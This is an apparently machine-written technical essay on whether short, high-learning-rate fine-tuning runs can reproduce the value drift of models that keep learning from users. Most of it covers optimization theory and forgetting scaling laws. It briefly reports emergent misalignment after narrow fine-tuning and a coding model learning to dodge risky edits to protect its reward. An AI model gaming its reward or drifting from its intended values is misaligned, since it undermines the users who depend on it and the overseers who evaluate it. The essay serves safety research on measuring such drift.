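# Whether compressed fine-tuning runs can mimic slow value drift accumulated over long deployments

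## What a compressed run assumes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on new and usually narrower data. Some safety researchers are interested in how a model's behaviour would change if it kept learning after release. A model that learned from its users' conversations every day might, over half a year, come to refuse less, flatter more, or pursue aims its developers never intended. Instead of waiting half a year, a researcher can run a short fine-tuning job with a high learning rate and treat the result as a preview. Such a compressed run assumes that a few large updates leave a model roughly where months of small updates would have left it.

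To see what the claim involves, one needs a picture of what an update is. A language model consists of numbers, its weights, often billions of them, which determine how it continues a given text. In training, a program feeds the model a batch (a small set of examples), measures the error in the model's output, and calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. The result of the calculation is the gradient. The program then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. One such shift is an update, or step. In the plainest method,

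new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, the number that scales how far each update moves the weights. Summing the learning rate over all steps gives the cumulative learning rate, which for a constant rate is simply η times the number of steps.

Value drift is a lasting change in what a model tends to favour, refuse or pursue, caused by updates after its initial alignment training. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on new data. After a month of updates on legal work, for example, a model that can no longer translate Portuguese has forgotten something, while one that translates as well as ever but now helps with forged documents has drifted. The two can overlap, because a model's refusals also come from earlier training and are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. But most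 of the careful measurement concerns lost abilities, and how much of it applies to values is an open question.

### 180 updates or six

Suppose a company updates an assistant's weights once a day, on that day's conversations, for 180 days. A laboratory pools the same data into six batches of thirty days each and makes one update on each batch. The compression factor, the number of updates in the slow process divided by the number in the compressed run, is 30. If the company's learning rate is 0.000001, its cumulative learning rate is 0.00018. The laboratory can match that figure by setting its own rate to 0.00003, thirty times as high.

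A compressed run assumes that earlier updates change later gradients too little to matter. Thirty daily updates at learning rate η move the weights by η times the sum of thirty gradients. One pooled update at 30η moves them by 30η times the average of thirty gradients, which is the same amount if the gradients are the same. But the gradients differ, because the company calculates the gradient for day 17 on a model that sixteen updates have already changed, while the laboratory calculates it on the model as it stood before day 1. The assumption becomes safe in the small-step limit, where the learning rate shrinks, the steps multiply and training approaches a smooth path. A laboratory that raises its learning rate thirtyfold is moving away from that limit.

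### Why researchers compress anyway

The obvious reason to compress a run is to save time. Comparing five kinds of training data, with three repetitions of each to allow for chance, would take fifteen half-year deployments, while the compressed version might take a few days.

Slow drift is also hard to detect because each update changes the model so little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) considers a fine-tuned model whose misalignment rate, the share of its answers that a judge marks as misaligned, rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Even two runs of an unchanged model can give different rates, because the model's answers vary and the AI judge makes mistakes. With a thousand answers per model, the rise is from about four misaligned answers to about nine, a difference that chance can easily produce. If the same rise were spread evenly over 180 daily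 updates, each update would add one misaligned answer in 36,000. Detecting a single day's change would take something like forty million answers from each of the two models, even with a perfect judge, and nobody will run that test. Concentrating the change in a few large updates brings it above the noise.

A laboratory run also lets researchers control the cause of drift. To create drift of known strength, the same work fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. Harmful advice clearly shifted the models toward self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests, far more than correct advice did. In a live product, data, users and software all change at once, so it would be hard to tell which of them had caused the drift.

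The case for compressed runs is good because short runs do change values, sometimes dramatically. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. But such results do not show that the change resembles the one slow learning would have produced.

### What already learns in use

The last reason for compressing is that there are few slow processes to observe, though how few depends on what counts as learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. At the first, a system accumulates information within a single conversation and loses it at the end. At the second, it writes to an external store, such as a memory file, and reads it back in later sessions. Experiences after deployment change the system's own parameters only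 at the third level. The first two levels are in wide use, but the third was still mostly a matter of research when they wrote in May 2026.

Value drift here means a change in values that comes from changes to a model's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has usually looked up stored text, and its weights have not changed. Stored text can change how a system behaves, and values may shift through reflection or shared memory as well as through training. But a memory file has no learning rate, and its owner can delete a line from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights.

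By that standard, the large general-purpose assistants do not learn from their users as they go. Their developers collect feedback, then train, test and release a new version. According to the same post, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models as of January 2026 and was still some way off. Forgetting is a large part of the reason, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites it to explain why current language models are largely static. There is also less to gain than one might expect. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of expert-checked tasks in six domains, found that leaving past experience in the model's context worked better than mechanisms built for continual learning. The pattern is older than language models, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, observe that agents trained by reinforcement learning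 (learning from rewards) typically stop learning once deployed, although clicks, completed rides and accepted code suggestions keep supplying feedback.

The best documented exception is Composer, a coding model made by the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. Running continuously for 180 days, this process would produce 864 versions, so the daily schedule in the example above is, if anything, slow. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next step.

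The practice is also becoming a service. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million for a platform that automatically retrains openly available models on feedback from a client's applications. Its named clients include Nvidia and Harvey, which makes legal software. The founders stress that people keep control of the training.

Other cases only sound similar. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a laboratory system that edits its own weights to improve at mathematics, but every session starts from the original weights, so nothing accumulates. Much of what users experience as a changing model is a series of separate releases, sometimes under the same name. Medical device regulators have terms for this distinction. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) places "adaptive" models, which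 are retrained in distinct stages, between locked models and those that learn continuously.

Weight-updating products exist at the end of 2026, but they are specialised, and their makers publish results about usefulness. Jackson and colleagues report that 2.28% more of the model's edits survived in users' code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They give no measurements of honesty or refusals over time. A researcher studying how values change over six months of such training therefore has almost no public data to compare with a compressed run.

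### What compression changes

Going from 180 updates to six alters five things at once, and any of them could be responsible for what the laboratory finds.

The most obvious difference between a compressed run and a long deployment is the size of each update. If the compressed run matches the deployment's cumulative learning rate, its steps are thirty times as large, and steps that large can damage the model more because of their size than because of what is in the data.

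Compression also reduces the number of updates. After each daily update, the assistant gives slightly different answers, and the next gradient depends on those answers, so one update can correct an overshoot in the previous one. The slow process has 179 opportunities for such a correction, compared with five in the compressed run. There is little evidence on how the slow process behaves in this respect. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls updates with very few gradient steps and tightly limited compute "underexplored", though they are closer to what a deployed system would need.

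Pooling also changes how the data are ordered and mixed. If users bring tax questions in the first week of a month and complaints in the fourth, the company's model trains on one and then the other, while the laboratory's model trains on both mixed together. Many laboratory runs differ even more from deployment because they use a single narrow dataset throughout. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They compared each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and found that the difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding that difference back into the model made it produce text resembling its training data. They suspect a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data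 mostly removed the effect. They conclude that such models may be unrealistic proxies for broader fine-tuning. This applies to compressed runs only indirectly, because the study varied the breadth of the data and not the number or size of the updates.

In a long deployment, the model also influences its later data. What users type on day 40 depends partly on what the assistant told them on day 39. Part of Composer's reward, for example, came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not lower its score. If uncorrected, this habit would have sharply reduced the number of edits, and so the editing data available for the next round. A laboratory can reproduce such a loop only by putting each new version back in front of users or simulated users, as the prototype in *Online Experiential Learning for Language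 Models* (2026) does between rounds of training. The six-update run uses a fixed record instead, which makes it hard to say that it trains on "the same data" as the slow process. A record from the slow process exists only if somebody has already run that process, while a record from a frozen model comes from a deployment in which no drift took place.

Finally, a compressed run takes perhaps an afternoon to represent 180 days of deployment, during which both facts and people change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* built a test solely from the differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia. People may come to rely on a system, tire of it, or return after a month away with other purposes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that tests vary repetition, order and the pauses between sessions, but warns that simulated trust or dependence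 does not establish those outcomes in people. A log of old conversations preserves some of these changes, but it can include people's reactions to six months with the drifting model only if they actually used that model for six months.

### Three standards of success

A compressed run may need to reproduce the direction, the amount or the whole course of the drift, depending on its purpose. Let v(t) be a measured trait of the deployed model on day t, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses, and let w(k) be the same trait after k laboratory updates. Both start from the same model, so w(0) = v(0). The run gets the direction right if w(6) lies on the same side of the starting value as v(180). It gets the amount right if w(6) is close to v(180), and the course right if w(k) is close to v(30k) at each of the six steps. Each standard includes the one before it. The standards apply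 to each trait separately, so a run might match the deployed model on refusals but differ greatly from it on flattery.

In a hypothetical example, a deployed model's refusal rate falls from 98% to 90% within two months and stays there. A laboratory run that ends at 70% matches only the direction of the change. A run that falls in even steps to 90% also matches the amount, but not the timing. Anyone relying on it would expect a steady decline and look for trouble in the sixth month, although the drop happened in the first two.

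Final scores hide this kind of error. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an endpoint cannot show when a benefit appeared, or whether it vanished and came back. It rates a short protocol that tests before learning, straight after it and again after a later update above a long history with one score at the end. The course of drift can vary with the training method. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained one model on seven tasks in succession by three methods. With one method, the model's internal representations had drifted by 25% after the first task and then stayed at that level, while with the other two the drift kept accumulating.

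Even a flat performance curve can hide slow change. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), speech-recognition models learning a dialect first got much worse at standard Mandarin, then recovered and levelled off. The plateau apparently hid two processes that partly cancelled, repair of the early damage and slow forgetting. The forgetting became visible when a copy of the model skipped the first ten steps and so avoided most of the collapse. Both experiments concern abilities and representations, not values. Still, if value training has a similar early phase, a run of six updates could consist entirely of that phase.

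A researcher who wants to know whether customer feedback pushes refusals up or down needs only the direction of drift, but a regulator needs more. The Oxford post suggests drift bounds, under which a deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and be evaluated again if it moves too far. A regulator would need to know how much the model drifts to set such a bound from laboratory runs, and how the drift develops over time to decide how often to check it.

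## When a few large updates equal many small ones: the theory

Under the right conditions, a compressed run reproduces the whole course of a slow one, and the reason lies in the update rule itself. Write w(k) for the weights after k updates, L for the loss (the number that measures the model's error) and ∇L for its gradient. Moving the learning rate to the other side, the rule becomes

[w(k+1) − w(k)] / η = −∇L(w(k)).

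Now measure time by the cumulative learning rate, t = kη, instead of by the number of updates. The left side is then the change in the weights divided by the time it took. As η shrinks and the steps multiply, it turns into a rate of change, and the rule turns into a differential equation:

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Its solution, called the gradient flow, is a smooth path from the starting weights. The learning rate no longer appears in the equation, so the position on the path depends only on t. In the running example, the 180 daily updates and the six pooled ones both reach t = 0.00018, so they should end at nearly the same weights. They should also nearly match along the way, since the laboratory's second update ends at the same t as the company's sixtieth.

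Each update follows a straight line, while the true path curves. The line starts in the right direction, so each update's error is proportional to η². Reaching a given t takes t/η updates, so the total error is proportional to η. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) states both results. Thirtyfold compression should therefore make the total error about thirty times as large, which does no harm if the error was tiny to begin with.

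The argument holds only under three conditions. First, L must be the same function throughout, which requires a fixed mix of data. If users' requests change from month to month, the loss changes too, and the compressed run must switch data at the same values of t. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that the gradient changes gradually as the weights move. Third, each step must be small enough for the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes along a given direction. A careful researcher can keep the data and the loss the same in a compressed run, but compression always makes the steps larger, so the third condition becomes harder to meet.

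Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, checked the argument on small networks by plotting runs against t instead of the step count, so that 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 line up with 50 at 0.02. For many networks the runs coincided until the steps became too large for the curvature, but they did not coincide for a deep linear network or a Transformer. The Transformer result counts against applying the argument to today's language models, which are Transformers. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found some support for the argument in very small language models, where the learning rate times the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was constant at low learning rates.

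### Steep directions fail first

The simplest curved loss is a parabola, L(x) = ½ax², where x is the distance of one weight from its best value and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa, and n updates multiply it by (1 − ηa)ⁿ. Gradient flow over the same total time, ηn, multiplies it by e^(−aηn).

Suppose two runs have the same cumulative learning rate of 1. The slow run takes 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and the fast run takes 10 steps at 0.1, a compression factor of 100. The table gives the share of the starting distance that remains.

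| Curvature | Gradient flow | 1,000 steps of 0.001 | 10 steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0010 |
| 19 | 0.000000006 | 0.000000005 | 0.349 |
| 25 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 58 |

At curvature 1, the two runs' remaining distances from the bottom differ by about 5%, which few experiments on values could detect. At curvature 5, the fast run is much closer to the bottom, but both have nearly reached it. At 19, every large step overshoots the bottom and lands nine tenths as far away on the other side, so a third of the distance remains after ten steps, while the slow run has nearly reached the bottom. At 25, each large step ends one and a half times as far from the bottom as it began, and ten of them multiply the error by about 58. A run diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 for the fast run and 2,000 for the slow one.

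A real network's weights can move in many directions, and the loss has its own curvature in each. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and the largest is called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give the example of a bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, gradient descent settles in both directions, while at 0.11 it settles in the shallow direction and diverges in the steep one.

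A compressed run can therefore copy the slow process well in most directions but do great damage in a few steep ones. If a model's refusals depended on those steep directions, the laboratory would report a collapse that slow learning would never have caused. If they depended on shallow directions instead, the run might reproduce the change in refusals accurately even though it had damaged the model's other abilities. We cannot tell from the theory which directions refusals depend on.

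The loss can also curve downward, like the top of a hill, and there the fast run moves less than the slow one. At a curvature of −3, the slow run multiplies its distance from the top by 20 and the fast run by only 13.8. Small differences between two runs grow in the same way, which is why the proven bounds on the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially with time. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that these bounds are far too pessimistic in practice, and that nobody has explained why the gap stays so small.

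### Noise grows with the step

The calculation above used exact gradients. In practice a gradient comes from one batch of data, and another batch would have given a different one. Suppose that the noise in each gradient is independent of the rest and has variance s², and that nothing pulls a weight back once noise has displaced it. Each update then adds η²s² to the variance of the weight's final position, and n updates add

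nη²s² = (nη) × η × s².

The laboratory has matched the cumulative learning rate, nη, but the remaining factor of η is larger in the fast run by the compression factor. With a cumulative rate of 1 and s² = 1, the slow run ends with a variance of 0.001 and the fast run with 0.1. Compressing the run a hundredfold multiplies the variance by 100, and repeats of the fast run scatter ten times as widely as repeats of the slow one. A researcher who ran the fast version only once could easily mistake some of this random variation for drift.

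More data per step solves this problem. If each large step averages 100 times as many examples, the variance of its gradient falls to s²/100 and the totals agree. The pooled updates in the running example do this automatically. A laboratory that raises the learning rate but keeps its usual batch size gets the right average movement with too much noise.

When the loss does pull weights back, the variance stops growing and, if the steps are small, settles near ηs²/(2a), which still depends on the learning rate. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) describes training at a constant rate as a descent phase followed by a fluctuation phase. A compressed run that has reached the fluctuation phase will keep fluctuating more than the deployment it imitates, unless its batches are also larger.

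Under the linear scaling rule, engineers who make the batch κ times as large also multiply the learning rate by κ. They use the rule to spread training over many processors, but it can also compress training into fewer updates. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the rule by treating the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature. At a constant temperature, n updates at rate η are equivalent to one at rate nη, as long as the rates stay far below a critical value.

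A more general argument adds noise to the gradient flow, which turns it into a stochastic differential equation:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηΣ) dW.

Here Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise, which describes its size and direction, and dW is random jitter. Making the batch κ times as large divides Σ by κ, and multiplying η by κ restores the product ηΣ, so both runs approximate the same equation. The approximation applies to averages over many repetitions, so a laboratory can use it to estimate the average drift of many similar deployments, but a single laboratory run need not match a single deployment.

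The equation is an approximation. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that the existing proof covers only unrealistically small learning rates. To test larger ones, they replaced each update with several smaller, noisier updates, using a method that provably approaches the equation as the number of replacements grows. If the results stay the same, the equation describes the original training well. The results did stay the same for an image classifier trained with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8. With batches of 1,024 and a rate of 6.4, which follows the linear rule at a compression factor of only eight, the results settled on a different course from that of actual training.

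Li and colleagues also worked out how far one can go. For networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, they proved that the rule must fail once κ exceeds roughly

2 × (1 + noise variance / squared gradient),

where the 2 reflects how large a mismatch they tolerate. If the noise variance is nine times the squared length of the average gradient, the limit is 20. Up to a point, a larger batch removes noise and so earns a larger step. Beyond that point there is little noise left to remove, and a larger step is simply a longer jump in one direction. In their experiments the rule broke close to the predicted limit, and a single run with small batches was enough to estimate it. Someone planning a compressed run could do the same before choosing a compression factor. The proof does assume that training has reached a steady state, and a short fine-tuning run has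 probably not got that far.

### Adam needs a different rule

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam rather than the plain update rule. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Each update is the first average divided by the square root of the second, multiplied by the learning rate. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with consistently large ones.

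Adam needs a different compression rule because it divides the gradient by the root of its average square. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) starts with the case where the noise is much larger than the average gradient, so the divisor is roughly s, the typical size of the noise. After k updates at learning rate η, the average displacement is proportional to kη/s and the variance to kη². A batch κ times as large reduces s by a factor of √κ, so keeping both quantities unchanged requires raising the learning rate by a factor of √κ and dividing the number of updates by κ. In the paper's equation for Adam, k updates correspond to a time of kη², instead of kη as for SGD.

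A laboratory that uses Adam and pools its data would therefore be wrong to match the cumulative learning rate. Under Adam, the thirtyfold rate in the running example would make the average drift about 5.5 times too large (the square root of 30) and the variance 30 times too large. The square-root rule gives a rate of about 0.0000055. If the laboratory kept its batches at one day's size, the thirtyfold rate would give the right average drift, but still 30 times the variance.

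Adam's β₁ setting also needs rescaling. It is the share of the running average of gradients that carries over from one update to the next, and the rule replaces it with 1 − κ(1 − β₁). Marek and colleagues use 0.9, a common choice. For that value, tenfold compression gives a new β₁ of zero and thirtyfold compression gives −2, which is impossible for a share, so the thirtyfold run in the example cannot follow the rule with ordinary settings. This happens because at 0.9 Adam averages over roughly the last ten gradients, or ten days of the deployment, and an update that covers thirty days cannot reproduce a ten-day average.

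The rule works fairly well within its range. When Malladi and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on small images, they found performance gaps of at most 3%. In larger experiments, the gaps were at most 1.5% in accuracy for vision models and 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for language models. But the mathematics only works when noise dominates the average gradient, and they show that no such equation can exist when the average gradient is much larger than the noise. Heavy pooling pushes training toward that second case.

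The rule can be inaccurate even where noise dominates. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) examines it for RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam, and finds that it preserves the equation but changes the starting value of one quantity in it, so the two processes still differ. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) finds that, in a noisy quadratic model, directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can favour different rules. If real networks behave this way, no single learning rate compresses every direction correctly.

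Most of this work also aims to preserve loss or accuracy, because that is what engineers want from a larger batch. Two models can have the same accuracy and still refuse different requests. A scaling rule that passes every published test may produce weights that perform equally well but differ from those that many small updates would produce, and that difference could be decisive for a study of values.

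### Where large steps lead

Large steps also steer training toward particular regions of the weights, even without any noise. Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) that gradient descent follows the flow of a slightly different loss more closely than the flow of L itself. The modified loss is

L + (η/4) × |∇L|²,

so training behaves as if it carried a penalty for places where the loss is steep. In the parabola with curvature 1, this term explains nearly the whole gap between the runs. Ordinary gradient flow leaves 0.368 of the distance, the modified flow leaves 0.350, and the ten large steps leave 0.349.

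*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives an implicit penalty that small-batch training places on the size of each batch's gradient. This penalty also discourages weights at which the gradients vary between batches. If a laboratory combines κ batches into one and multiplies the learning rate by κ, the penalty from this variation stays roughly constant, because the larger batch reduces the variation by about as much as the higher rate strengthens the penalty on it. The penalty on the overall gradient, however, becomes κ times as strong. A compressed run is therefore pushed more strongly toward flat regions than the slow process, even when its noise matches perfectly. It is an open question whether a flatter region means more or less change in a model's values.

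The modified loss stops being useful once the steps are too large for the curvature. For the parabola with curvature 25, it predicts faster convergence, but the actual steps diverge. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that real networks behave differently. They trained networks on all their data at every step and tracked the sharpness, which tended to rise until it reached 2/η, the threshold beyond which steps on a parabola diverge. The weights began to oscillate, and the loss rose for a while. Then the sharpness stopped rising and hovered just above 2/η, while the loss resumed its uneven decline. They named this regime the edge of stability.

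Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain why the swings do not keep growing. Let x be the size of a swing along the steepest direction and S the sharpness. Averaged over the swings, the gradient has an extra term equal to the gradient of S multiplied by half the average of x². Larger swings therefore make each update lower the sharpness more, which shrinks the swings. By averaging out the swings, they obtained a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the ordinary gradient but keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. In an experiment with a small image model, gradient descent stayed close to this path and moved far from the ordinary gradient flow.

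The learning rate therefore limits the sharpness, and a rate thirty times as high reduces the maximum to a thirtieth. The slow process can enter sharper regions that the compressed run cannot. The compressed run may still learn the task well. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues estimated that one image network would need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% accuracy while staying on the gradient flow, along which its sharpness rose from about 6 to more than 2,200. At a learning rate of 0.16, training to the same accuracy took 329 steps, a fiftyfold compression, but the network took a different route and ended with different weights.

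The ceiling on sharpness holds only while the learning rate stays high. When the same researchers cut the rate from 0.01 to about 0.0067, sharpness immediately began rising again. A model that looks stable at the end of a compressed run may therefore keep changing if training continues at the deployment's lower rate.

Six updates are probably too few for the sharpness to climb very far, so the starting sharpness matters more in the shortest runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which can leave a released model too sharp to train stably at a much higher rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cite work by Lewkowycz and colleagues on networks that were too sharp for their learning rate at the start of training. Some of these networks became unstable and then jumped to a flatter region, an effect known as a catapult. A compressed run could begin with such a jump,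 whereas the slow process would have none.

These results come mainly from training on the full dataset at every step. With small batches, sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead to flatter regions.

### Resets, warmup, weight decay and rounding

The theory treats the slow process as one long run. In a real deployment, each day's update may be a separate job that loads the model, trains it, saves it and stops. Splitting the run this way adds effects unrelated to step size.

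If the job saves only the weights, Adam's running averages are lost and start again from zero the next day. Adam corrects for the empty averages, so the first update after a reset divides each gradient by its own size. Every weight then moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, however small its gradient was. With one update a day, a day with hardly any feedback moves the model as far as a day full of complaints. If the job also saved the averages, Adam would scale that day's small gradients against the larger ones from busier days, and they would have little effect.

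The compressed run has a similar problem, but only once. Malladi and colleagues note that Adam's first steps can be erratic while its running averages fill up, and their guarantee applies only after a warm-up phase that both runs must finish in the same state. The average of squared gradients often covers about a thousand steps, so a run of six updates ends long before that average fills. They add that the scaling rule works in practice without a warm-up phase, though their test runs were much longer than six steps. To imitate a deployment with daily optimizer resets, a laboratory would have to reset its own optimizer too, and a six-update run offers few chances to do that.

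Many training programs also include a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of each job. Suppose a daily session has 100 steps and the rate climbs evenly to its full value over the first 20. Those 20 steps are equivalent to only 10.5 steps at the full rate, so the session's cumulative learning rate is 9.5% lower than it would be without warmup. A deployment loses those 9.5 steps every day, while a single long run loses them only once. If a session lasts just ten steps, the rate reaches only half its full value, and the session is equivalent to 2.75 full-rate steps. Researchers who want to match a deployment should therefore add up the learning rates it actually used.

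Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, causes less trouble. In the usual version, each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Many updates together multiply them by about e^(−λ × cumulative learning rate), so runs with equal cumulative rates shrink the weights equally. The square-root rule for Adam lowers the cumulative rate by a factor of √κ, so the laboratory has to multiply λ by √κ to keep the shrinkage the same.

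Over very long periods, decay can also change how fast a model learns. In the networks with normalization layers that Li and colleagues study, the overall size of the weights does not affect the output, but it does affect how much an update changes the network's behaviour. Under the plain update rule, weights 10% smaller make each update about 23% more effective. Decay and gradient updates come into balance after on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. A slow deployment might end before reaching that balance, and a compressed run that starts with the weights already in balance would not reproduce the gradual change in learning speed.

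Rounding can erase small updates. Computers often store a model's weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1.0 in this format is 1.0078. If a program adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the result is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078, so it rounds back to 1.0. A hundred such updates in a row leave the weight at 1.0, while a single update of 0.1 takes it to about 1.10, even though the two should be equal by cumulative learning rate.

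An update generally changes a weight only if it exceeds somewhere between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. In the running example with Adam, steps can be about as large as the learning rate. The company's steps of 0.000001 would therefore change only weights smaller than about 0.0005, while the laboratory's steps of 0.00003 would change weights up to about 0.008. In this respect a compressed run exaggerates drift, because it moves weights that the slow process cannot.

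Most serious training software avoids losing small updates to rounding by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, whose spacing near 1.0 is about 0.0000001. Another remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, though this adds some noise. But the 32-bit copy preserves small updates across sessions only if it is saved and reused. If a company saves each day's model in bfloat16 and starts the next day from that file, it discards most changes too small for the format, and half a year of daily training could leave many of the weights unchanged.

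## What forgetting studies say about step size and step count

In theory, a compressed run copies a slow one if its steps are small enough, but the theory gives no figure for how small they must be in a real language model. Studies of forgetting come closest to supplying one. Old abilities are easy to test before and after fine-tuning, so researchers have measured how much of these abilities models lose, over thousands of runs at many learning rates. But most of these studies had another purpose, usually to help developers add a skill to a model cheaply, and few isolate step size.

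### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result from quantities such as model size and amount of data. If a law for forgetting covered both the number and the size of updates, a researcher could calculate the effect of compression without running the slow process.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fitted an early law of this kind. It fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on two datasets: OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a set of 100 news articles more recent than the model. Training used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The matrix size varied between runs, and each run lasted 260 steps.

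Accuracy can understate forgetting, because a model can lose some correct answers while gaining others. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on hard reasoning questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of them. Kalajdzievski therefore compared the tuned model with the original instead of with the correct answers. The measure, F, is a cross-entropy on Wikipedia text that rises as the tuned model gives less probability to the original's predictions.

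F turned out to follow a straight line:

F = s − c × (loss on the new data),

where c is about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles. The line explains about 95% of the variation in the first case and 97% in the second. The better a model had fitted the new data, the more it had forgotten, almost regardless of how many parameters the run had tuned. A second formula gives F from the number of tuned parameters, P, and the number of steps, N:

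F = K − C × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ.

The other letters are fitted constants. For OpenOrca, α is about 0.035, β about 0.147 and ρ about 7.7, and the values for the news articles are similar. Forgetting grows with every step, but more and more slowly.

The learning rate appears in neither formula. N counts steps of the size used in the experiments, so entering 180 for half a year of daily updates would treat each small update as a full-size one. If the deployment's learning rate were a thirtieth of the experimental rate, the small-step limit would suggest entering 6 instead. But Kalajdzievski left the first 50 steps out of the fit as warmup, so 6 is outside the range of the data. The fitted range of 50 to 260 steps would correspond to 1,500 to 7,800 small updates, or roughly four to 21 years of daily training. This conversion also assumes that the experimental rate was low enough for the small-step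 limit to apply, which can't be checked using a law fitted without varying the rate.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, worked on a larger scale. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including legal documents and computer code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They also varied the amount of replay, mixing in between none and 5% of text from the original pretraining source. The 1,500 runs gave a law for the loss on pretraining text:

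loss after = loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp) × M]^α + E.

D is the number of tokens of new data, M is the number of model parameters, and p is the share of replay. The constants depend on the kind of text. α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, β from 0.10 to 0.48, and B from 263 to 9,135. For GitHub code, the middle term is 0.57 for the smallest model trained on 30 million tokens without replay. Adding 1% replay reduces it to 0.10. For the largest model without replay, it is 0.07. Doubling the data raises the term by about 26%.

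This law has no term for steps or learning rate either. Bethune and colleagues measured each run at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest, so the number of steps varied between runs. They kept the learning rate constant at a thirtieth of the model's peak pretraining rate, a fraction they chose after trying others on one model and one kind of text. The two largest models had a lower peak pretraining rate, so they were fine-tuned at 0.00001, while the others were fine-tuned at about 0.000033. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from the lower rate.

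One check suggests that the rate mattered little. A law fitted only to the three smaller models, on at most 3 million tokens, predicted the loss of the larger two with an average error of 0.83%. This is less accurate than it sounds, because the error is a percentage of the whole loss. On a loss of 3 it comes to 0.025, over a third of the 0.07 calculated above.

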